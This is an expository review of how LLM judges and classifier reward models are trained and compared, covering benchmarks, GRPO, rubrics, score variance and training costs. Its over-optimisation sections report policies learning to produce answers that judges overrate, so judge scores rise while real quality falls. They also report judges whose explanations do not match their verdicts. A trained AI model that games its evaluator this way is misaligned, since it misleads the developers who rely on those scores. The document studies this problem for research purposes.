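Later models rank closer to the order their general ability would suggest. On OSReward, the July 2026 test of computer-use agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored highest, about 9 points above GPT-4o. General ability does improve judging over two years, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two models from the same year will judge better.

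### Reasoning with the backbone held fixed

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemma models as three types of solution checker (*Generative Verifiers*, 2024). The first was a classifier that estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The second answered "Is the answer correct?" with a single word, and its score was the probability it gave to "Yes". The third wrote out a step-by-step check before answering the same question.

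In one of their examples, the written check caught a pricing mistake that the classifier missed. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. A model's solution counts the bundle as $8 and concludes that he saves $42. The bundle actually costs $16, because the $10 applies to each service, so he saves $34. The classifier gave the wrong solution a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the model that wrote out its check gave it 0.0015.

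Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues then used these models for best-of-N sampling, and the version with written reasoning did best. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model picked among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The same model, trained only on grade-school problems, raised the share solved in a set of competition problems from 28% to 44.6%.

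The models in these comparisons shared a backbone but were trained on different information. The reasoning model learned from checks written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had access to a reference solution, while the classifier learned only from labels of right and wrong. At test time, the reasoning model also averaged its score over 32 separate checks, while the classifier ran once. Part of the reasoning model's lead could therefore come from better training information and more computation.

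In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating each cause. They built every evaluator on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about general requests. The table gives accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs held back from training.

| | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 52.3 | 67.8 |
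| Trained on preferences | about 73 to 74 | 73.9 |

Reasoning added 15.5 points to the untrained judge and practically nothing to the trained one. An ordinary Bradley-Terry classifier also scored about 73 to 74. On familiar material, either training or reasoning alone seemed to produce similar scores, with training's slightly higher.

The output form mattered much more on unfamiliar material. Mahan and colleagues report that their trained judges beat Bradley-Terry classifiers by 10% to 45% on tasks unlike the training data. A classifier trained on 61,000 pairs may rely on features that work only for those pairs. The Skywork team's later classifier, trained on 26 million pairs, did very well on RewardBench 2's new prompts, so broader data can evidently fix much of this weakness.

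*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a benefit from reasoning even on familiar material. It trained judges to predict preferences between short stories, and those that reasoned first beat those that gave only an answer at every model size tested. But the benefit may not come from reasoning alone, because the answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning. The preference labels came from another trained judge, which agreed with human votes 79% of the time on stories it hadn't seen.

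Developers can also make a model write more without training it. Kalra and Tang had GPT-4o argue for and against each of two answers in four separate calls, then had GPT-4o read the arguments and decide. This method scored 63.6 on JudgeBench, compared with 56.6 for GPT-4o alone, and nearly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kalra and Tang work at Haize Labs, which offers such judges through its API, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, a 7-point gain with the same weights is about as large as many that papers attribute to better models.

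Sampling several assessments and taking a majority vote is an even simpler way to use more computation. If a judge is right about a pair 70% of the time, a majority of five independent assessments is right 84% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Voting pushes each verdict towards the one the judge usually gives, so it reduces occasional errors but makes consistent misunderstandings worse. With enough samples, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which the judge is right more often than not.

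Averaging also helps when ranking many answers. A single yes or no leaves most of them tied, but the average over 32 checks can take many different values. This lets a judge make some of the fine distinctions that a classifier makes by design, though it takes 32 times as much compute.

### How developers train a judge

Papers that introduce trained judges often claim that these combine the advantages of a classifier's training and a prompted judge's reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) makes this case for judging stories. Its 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with expert annotators on 68.3% of its test set, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry classifier. Even a 7-billion-parameter version reached 64.5%. The trained judge's lead over the two frontier models is informative because a general model may not share these annotators'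 taste in stories. Its lead over the classifier is harder to interpret, since 54.1% is so close to guessing that the classifier may have been poor.

Training a judge is harder than training a classifier because preference data rarely include good written assessments. They do record which answer won. *CE-RM* (2026) explains that this makes it easy to check the verdict of a judge that compares two answers, and that developers can use the result as a reward. RIGHTDIFF, the trained judge that Chen and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is a typical example.

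Its training begins with imitating a larger model. Chen and colleagues collected about 109,000 preference pairs and had a large Qwen model write a structured assessment of each, without telling it which answer was preferred. They discarded every assessment that reached the wrong verdict, then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce 50,000 of the rest. This taught it the format and a reasonable way of comparing answers.

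Next, the smaller model judged each of the remaining pairs eight times. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs on which it was right between two and six times, and drew 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning. They filtered the pairs this way because the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), learns from differences between attempts at the same task.

For each pair, the judge again writes eight assessments. In the simplest version, an assessment earns a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. GRPO then turns each reward r into an "advantage":

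advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose three of the eight verdicts are right. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each correct assessment gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes every token in the correct assessments more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A penalty keeps the judge close to the model from the imitation stage. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair, so pairs of medium difficulty are the most useful.

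The reinforcement stage often improves the judge more than the imitation stage. The next table shows three experiments with results for both. The third column shows results for judges trained to imitate assessments that had reached the right verdict. The last column shows results for judges that also learned from the difference between right and wrong assessments, through either GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two outputs relative to the worse.

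| Experiment | Untrained judge | After imitation | After learning from right and wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 67.8 | 67.4 | 73.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, RewardBench | 87.0 | 87.7 | 92.7 |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, stories | 60.0 | 60.7 to 64.7 | 83.2 |

Training a judge to imitate its own successful assessments gives it practice at what it can already do. Imitating another model helps only if that model is better. Yu and colleagues used assessments from GPT-4o, which scored 86.7 on RewardBench, slightly below their baseline, an untrained Qwen model. By contrast, OS-Shepherd-9B gained 9 points on OSReward by imitating frontier judges that were far ahead of it.

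The method doesn't work on every backbone. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a judge this way failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, although the same model made a usable classifier. Training succeeded only with a related model that already reasoned before answering, and the paper concludes that the method requires such a model. That conclusion may be too strong, because Yu and colleagues started from an ordinary base model and succeeded with DPO after an imitation stage, which may have taught the model to reason before answering.

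### When the verdict is right for the wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict gives equal credit to every token in a successful assessment, including any false claims. A judge could learn to pick the longer answer and then write a plausible justification for it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a judge that writes a rubric, compares the two answers on each criterion and then chooses a winner. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the judge's final accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its comparisons on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A language model derived the reference comparisons from human feedback, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions, which suggests that a judge's explanation may not be the cause of its verdict.

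The paper's remedy, STEP-GRM, adds a second reward. A separate model receives the two answers and one criterion, but not the rest of the assessment or the final verdict, and picks the answer that does better on that criterion. The judge is rewarded for agreeing with that choice. High-quality reference rubrics also guide the judge, but only during training. Accuracy on single criteria rose to 65.8% and final accuracy to 76.7%.

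RIGHTDIFF deals with the same problem by multiplying two rewards, one for a correct verdict and one for correctly identifying the differences between the answers. The judge first lists these differences and separates the ones that matter from differences in style. Another model then matches the judge's claims with a list of verified differences. If that list has four items and the judge's claims match two of them with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the second reward is 1.6 / 4, or 0.4. A correct verdict then earns 0.4 instead of 1, and a wrong verdict still earns nothing. To stop the judge from listing everything it can think of, Chen and colleagues count no more claims than there are items on the verified list.

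Both methods make sense, but they add only a little accuracy. STEP-GRM ends up 1.8 points more accurate than the judge trained on verdicts alone. The methods' main benefit is a more trustworthy explanation, which matters if people or programs use the explanation as well as the verdict.

### Rubrics

Prompted judges can use rubrics too, but a bad rubric makes them less accurate than having none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta had GPT-4o write criteria for each JudgeBench question without seeing the answers, then judge the answers by those criteria. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. A right answer and a wrong one may equally satisfy criteria that sound sensible in general, such as clarity or completeness.

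Shen and colleagues improved the rubrics by testing them on eight sample answers. If more than two samples satisfy a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The method also drops criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. With the refined rubrics, GPT-4o scored 73.3% on JudgeBench. The same method raised its score on human votes from Chatbot Arena from 67.1% to 73.7%.

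They also explain mathematically why repetition hurts. Suppose m equally weighted criteria each point towards the better answer with average strength μ and noise variance σ², and the noise in any two has correlation ρ. Their bound on the chance of a wrong verdict then becomes

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

If the criteria are independent, going from 7 to 20 of them nearly triples the fraction in the exponent. If their correlation is 0.2, the fraction grows only from 3.2μ²/σ² to 4.2μ²/σ², and adding more criteria can never raise it above 5μ²/σ². Shen and colleagues therefore give less weight to criteria that tend to agree.

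Some of GPT-4o's improvement from 55.6% to 73.3% may come from the help of a stronger model rather than from its own hidden ability as a judge. Half of the sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than GPT-4o. On a question with a definite answer, criteria based on Gemini's solutions could reveal what the right answer looks like. Showing GPT-4o the samples while it wrote its rubric, with no refinement, brought the score to 66.8%.

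In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the rubrics. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model first analysed 3,000 pairs of answers, quoting the passages that made one better, and turned the differences into short rubrics. The team kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the right winner. They then trained Qwen3-8B to write such rubrics. An untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, judging by the trained model's rubrics, scored 90.4 on RewardBench and 86.1 on RM-Bench. Training that judge on another 3,000 examples changed the scores to 92.0 and 85.8, so nearly all of the benefit came from the learned rubrics.

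The table compares these judges with both of their rivals. The scores come from several papers and some of the test conditions may differ.

| Evaluator | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDRRM 8B | Trained judge with rubrics | 92.0 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 93.7 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| RM-R1 32B | Trained judge with rubrics | 91.4 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
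| INF-ORM 70B | Classifier | 95.1 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| STEP-GRM 8B | Trained judge with rubrics | 87.2 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| RIGHTDIFF 8B | Trained judge with rubrics | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 93.8 | 67.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Classifier | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |

Trained judges outperform older classifiers because of their results on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is sometimes more elaborate than the right one. On RewardBench, RIGHTDIFF and STEP-GRM score below every classifier in the table. The only prompted judge in the table, GPT-4o, is again an outdated baseline.

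The top two rows give the most useful comparison, because both evaluators have a Qwen3-8B backbone. On that backbone, the best trained judge and the best classifier score almost the same, but the classifier was trained on 26 million preference pairs and the judge on 6,000 examples prepared by a much larger model. A developer with little data but access to a strong teacher model therefore has good reason to train a judge. However, Skywork's classifier on a Llama backbone scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, while even CDRRM's 14-billion-parameter version scored only 87.6. Trained judges are therefore not the best evaluators on these two benchmarks.

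### Whether the training carries over to new tasks

Training could also teach a judge to do well on familiar kinds of comparison without making it a better judge in general. Kalra and Tang raise this objection, citing earlier work where fine-tuned judges overfitted their training data. Mahan and colleagues' results give it some support, since their trained judges beat the same model without this training by 9% to 31% on familiar tasks but by only 2% to 6% on unfamiliar ones. Most of the trained judges' large advantage over classifiers on unfamiliar tasks must therefore have come from the general model and its reasoning.

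Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, found a case where training did harm. They tested several trained judges, including Yu and colleagues' RISE-Judge, on JudgerBenchV2, their own benchmark of real Chinese and English requests across ten kinds of task.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 79.7 | 23.2 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
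| RISE-Judge 7B | 88.2 | 40.5 | 72.6 | 46.1 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 91.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, untrained | 85.6 | 59.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| RISE-Judge 32B | 92.7 | 63.9 | 73.7 | 56.4 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 92.6 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 62.2 |

RISE-Judge 7B beats untrained Qwen by 8.5 points on RewardBench but loses to it by 11 on JudgerBenchV2. The loss could be partly due to how JudgerBenchV2 defines correct answers, which are the majority verdicts of three general language models. A prompted model may agree with those verdicts because it has similar preferences. But RISE-Judge 7B also follows instructions much less well, scoring 44.2 on a standard test where untrained Qwen scored 73.2. A judge with this weakness will struggle with any grading prompt that differs from those in its training. Yu and colleagues reported that their larger model kept its general abilities, but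 they relied on chat benchmarks, which may not reveal a decline in instruction following.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into the training of CompassJudger-2, as Yu and colleagues had done on a smaller scale. The 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 kept its ability to follow instructions and scored higher than the untrained model on all four benchmarks. Its 40-point gain on JudgeBench is probably somewhat inflated, because it was trained on graded answers to the kind of standard knowledge tests that JudgeBench draws its questions from. The 32-billion-parameter version improved on its untrained model only on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and scored slightly lower on RMB and the team's own benchmark.

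## Whether the more accurate evaluator trains a better model

The evidence mostly indicates that evaluators that pick the right answer more often also choose better answers for users. For training models, an evaluator's accuracy is only one of several things that matter. The main training experiments have used classifiers, so they provide little direct evidence about prompted judges.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

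Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models choose between answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of the open Tulu 3 chat model from early in its training, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, which covered subjects including maths, code, factual recall and instruction following. Each reward model scored the answers, and the team graded only the one it scored highest. The average grade correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best single predictor, and maths predicted results in both maths and code.

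Very bad reward models account for part of that correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 classifiers, including three they trained on swapped preferences. The correlation works out at 0.92 across all 17, but falls to 0.66 without those three. The benchmark seems to separate bad evaluators from good ones more reliably than it separates good ones from excellent ones, though 14 classifiers is a small sample.

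The team also chose a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that choosing among their answers mattered less. A developer with a strong model can therefore expect a better evaluator to help less, at least on tests as easy as these.

Malik and colleagues don't say whether any of the 113 was a prompted judge. The correlation could well be weaker for judges, because ties in their ratings make their choices partly random.

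### Training with PPO

PPO has the policy write answers and compares each answer's score with a predicted score. It then changes the policy's weights in small steps so that answers that beat the prediction become more likely. One of the team's PPO runs took 16 GPUs for two days, while testing an 8-billion-parameter classifier on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. Developers would save a lot of computing time if the benchmark could predict the outcome of a PPO run.

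Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. They reported each policy's best checkpoint.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, training prompts matching the policy's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
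| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, swapped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a classifier that scored only 55.6. In this setup, more accuracy didn't help once a reward model was reasonably good.

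The Llama classifiers had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing answers, but they worked poorly for training. The one that scored 72.9 improved the policy by less than half a point, even though its backbone was closely related to the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained. They advise applying a leading reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of using the leading model itself.

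All 17 reward models were trained classifiers that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. A prompted frontier judge usually comes from a different lineage than the policy, so it might do as badly as the Llama classifiers, though some indirect evidence suggests it need not. A version of Tulu 3 trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3, which is as good as nearly all the PPO runs. A judge from another company can evidently provide useful training labels, at least when it compares answers in advance instead of scoring a policy that is adapting to it.

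### Preference Proxy Evaluations

If the aim is to please people, their judgments are a better test of a trained policy than exam questions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which covers both reward models and prompted judges. In the first part, an evaluator predicts 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The second part has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, maths, science, code and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model, and a program has marked each answer right or wrong.

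The 32 answers resemble the training setting, where an evaluator has to compare many attempts by the same model. But a judge can't easily compare 32 answers at once, so Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each set and gave those to both kinds of evaluator.

Judges and classifiers scored almost the same. The best classifier, Athene-RM-70B, predicted 66.6% of votes on difficult prompts, about a percentage point less than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the pairs of right and wrong answers, Athene averaged 69% and Claude 68%. Changing the judge's prompt made a much larger difference. With another standard prompt, Claude's average on the pairs fell from 68% to 59%, and its maths score fell from 86% to 63%.

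To connect the benchmark with training, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model chose preferred and rejected answers from them, and DPO was used to train one policy on each set of choices. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. The table gives the resulting ratings, which have margins of error of about ten points.

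| Reward model used in training | Predicts human votes on hard prompts (%) | Picks the right answer of two (%) | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
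| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. These include both first-generation Skywork classifiers, which did very well on the first RewardBench. Frick and colleagues found that, among the strongest reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

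Accuracy in predicting human votes was the best guide to the Arena ratings in the table. The correlation is about 0.7, but with only nine reward models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. It rose to about 0.8 when the team used each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average. Frick and colleagues suspect that a policy can exploit any one weakness during training. If they are right, an evaluator with very uneven scores, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash on RewardBench 2, is riskier to train with than its average suggests.

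PPE tests both kinds of evaluator, but the nine it used to link scores to training outcomes were all classifiers, not prompted judges. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a judge that predicts votes well also trains a model well, though that is a reasonable guess.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, although reinforcement learning uses it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's answers to one prompt:

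Var(r) = average of (r(y) − mean score)² = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero, and so is the gradient used to update the policy, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the real reward by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power −⅓, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the limit. They also prove, for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast.

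The experiments used real language models and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of each answer, so that quality could be measured exactly. Five classifiers learned from ArmoRM's preferences. A sixth evaluator was an altered copy of ArmoRM that ranked answers in the same order but gave them scores closer together. On answers from the policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the classifiers ranked 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. The altered copy ranked every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the classifiers. Policies trained with the altered copy improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate classifiers.

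After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in real quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.40 with accuracy alone. The second correlation is negative partly because of the altered copy, which the team built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

A wide spread of scores helps only when better answers get higher scores. In another experiment, one publicly available classifier's scores had the largest variance for every policy, and training against it raised those scores the most. But the classifier was inaccurate, so real quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also changed from one policy to another, because a classifier that separates one model's answers well may hardly separate another's. This is a second reason, besides lineage, that no single leaderboard can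 rank reward models for training.

None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. That may explain why accuracy predicted Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results much better than their PPO results.

Razin and colleagues tested only classifiers, but their argument implies a problem for judges that give many answers the same rating. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, the variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

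Near-ties cause a different problem, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and so enlarges small gaps. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7, the 7 receives an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. Training then pushes the model strongly away from one answer over a single point, which might have been chance. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same record of a computer-use agent, with some randomness in its sampling, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. Average accuracy barely changed because the errors cancel out over a whole benchmark, but a policy learns from the individual verdicts.

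Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives finer scores. For example, a 0.6 probability of an 8 and a 0.4 probability of a 7 average to 7.6. This helps only if the judge's probabilities reflect real differences in quality.

### Over-optimisation

Selecting answers for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score, so the scores of the selected answers tend to overstate their quality. Suppose each score is the sum of real quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores will be about 2.5 above average, but the real quality of that answer will be only about 1.25 above average, with error accounting for the other half. With 1,000 answers, the highest score would be about 4.6 above average and the quality of that answer about 2.3.

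Under these assumptions, the score overstates quality, but quality keeps rising. Quality falls only when the highest scores come mostly from the evaluator's errors, for instance because a policy has learned to produce a kind of answer that the evaluator badly overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) established the standard way to study whether a more accurate evaluator trains a better model. Paying people to grade a policy throughout training would be very expensive, so a trusted "gold" evaluator replaces them. It labels data for training a smaller evaluator, the smaller evaluator trains the policy, and the gold evaluator scores the policy's answers. As training goes on, the smaller evaluator's scores keep rising while the gold scores level off and then fall.

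Later work with classifiers shows the same thing. In the coding part of PPE, many reward models chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32. Razin and colleagues found that, with long enough training, real quality stopped improving sooner with an imperfect classifier than with the ground truth, and could then decline. Models trained with their more accurate classifiers also tended to reach a given level of real quality with less drift from the starting model. Accuracy therefore protects against over-optimisation, even if it doesn't make early training faster.

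### Reasoning judges in training

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of using judges to train models. They wanted to see whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to over-optimise against. Their gold evaluator, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, rated about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9.

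The team then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some learned to give the score immediately. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold ones. The team used each judge to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average over the judge's possible ratings, which avoids most ties.

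The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the gold evaluator on fixed answers, and what happened to the gold scores of the policies they trained. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
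| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics was the most accurate, but it didn't train the best model. Every judge that gave only a score led to severe over-optimisation. Nearly all the policies trained with these judges eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it.

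The 8-billion-parameter judge that learned through reinforcement learning alone also reasoned, and it agreed with the gold evaluator as often as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge, but the policies trained with it deteriorated. Judges that had learned from short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, led to worse over-optimisation than judges that wrote about 200 tokens, and judges that wrote almost 1,000 gave the best results.

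Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the policy that the gold evaluator scored highest, and found that it had learned to produce answers that judges overrate. Its scores had stopped measuring quality, so they don't establish a clear win for reasoning judges. The team changed the gold evaluator's prompt several times but could not fix the problem.

More than one judge had this weakness. The same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was also tested on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with another model's. It scored 89.6 in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). A second policy, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 in creative writing and 86.2 on difficult prompts, almost the same as o3.

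The successful judges may have copied the gold evaluator's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that learned to exploit such a judge would then also exploit the gold evaluator, and the gold scores would rise without any improvement in quality. The judge that never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning presumably had different weaknesses, so exploiting them didn't raise the gold scores. This would explain why two judges with the same agreement score had such different effects, though the experiment doesn't prove it. If so, the judges whose policies visibly failed may not have been much worse for training than the ones whose policies seemed to succeed.

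The study provides less evidence about classifiers and frontier judges than its headline comparison suggests. Its score-only judges resemble classifiers because they write nothing before scoring, but they were trained to reproduce ratings rather than to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. No frontier model supplied the rewards. The closest substitute was a Qwen3 model used as a reasoning judge without further training, and it improved the policies very little. The closest test of classifiers is by Razin and colleagues, who used smaller policies and much shorter training runs. Both experiments used a model in place of human judgment. Of the training experiments covered here, only PPE's had people judge the finished policies, but it used a single round of DPO, which gives a policy fewer chances to exploit its evaluator.

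### What the scores cost

Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts with eight answers each, and a judge that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Rating one answer takes 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Rating all 800,000 answers then costs $2,400 for 1.2 billion input tokens and $4,000 for 400 million output tokens.

Eight answers make 28 pairs. If each comparison takes 2,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, the 2.8 million comparisons cost $14,000 for input and $14,000 for output. Among the variations in the table, those with short and long reasoning use the averages of 43 and 982 tokens that Liu, Yu and colleagues measured.

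| Method | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rates each answer, 500 tokens of output | 800,000 | $6,400 |
| Judge rates each answer, short reasoning | 800,000 | $2,700 |
| Judge rates each answer, long reasoning | 800,000 | $10,300 |
| Judge sees all eight answers at once | 100,000 | $2,200 |
| Judge compares every pair | 2.8 million | $28,000 |
| Judge compares every pair in both orders | 5.6 million | $56,000 |
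| 8B classifier scores each answer | 800,000 | About $30 |

The classifier's cost is a rough estimate. Malik and colleagues took about eight minutes to score the more than 7,000 answers in RewardBench 2 with an 8-billion-parameter model, apparently on one A100 GPU. At that speed, scoring 800,000 answers would take about 15 hours and cost $30 if the GPU costs $2 an hour. Longer answers or a more expensive GPU could make this several times higher, but the classifier would still cost far less than the cheapest judge in the table.

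Training the classifier adds little to the cost. Malik and colleagues used 64 GPU-hours for one pass through the preference data, or $128 at the same rate. Collecting good preference data can cost far more, especially if people have to check it, but the developer pays for it only once, however many answers the classifier then scores.

Showing a judge all eight answers together takes the least computation, but judges in earlier tests did worse on lists than on pairs. Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical as the number of answers grows. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with one that rated answers singly, and they didn't try it on a larger scale.

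Running an open judge on one's own hardware doesn't remove the cost either. In the same study, the reasoning judges used 32 A100 GPUs, as many as the policy did, for about 120 hours. That is 3,840 GPU-hours, or nearly $7,700 at $2 per GPU-hour, for judges with no more than 8 billion parameters.

Judging agents costs more because their records are long. At official list prices, Claude Opus 4.8 cost Sun and colleagues about ten cents for each record of a computer-use agent, compared with 0.8 cents for a rating in the example above. Over a long training run, a developer could easily spend more on judging than on computing for the policy itself, which makes a small trained judge or a classifier attractive even if it is a little less accurate.

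### Which evaluators developers use for which tasks

Developers need neither kind of evaluator where a program can check the answer, as in much of maths and code. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe training on such checks as very effective for reasoning, but say that reward models and judges remain the main source of feedback for requests without a checkable answer. Prompted judges are most clearly useful where a written policy or a list of requirements defines a good answer, because the developer can put that text in the prompt. OpenAI, for example, has used reasoning models as judges when training its models to follow safety rules.

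Agents are another case, because they can finish a task in many ways and it is easier for a developer to list what a good result must include than to collect enough preference pairs to train a classifier. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, say that rubrics have become standard for rewarding and evaluating agents. They tested how reliably 18 models check a single criterion, using 2,458 human-labelled cases. Some were research reports of about 7,000 tokens, and others were records of coding agents' work, averaging 49,000 tokens.

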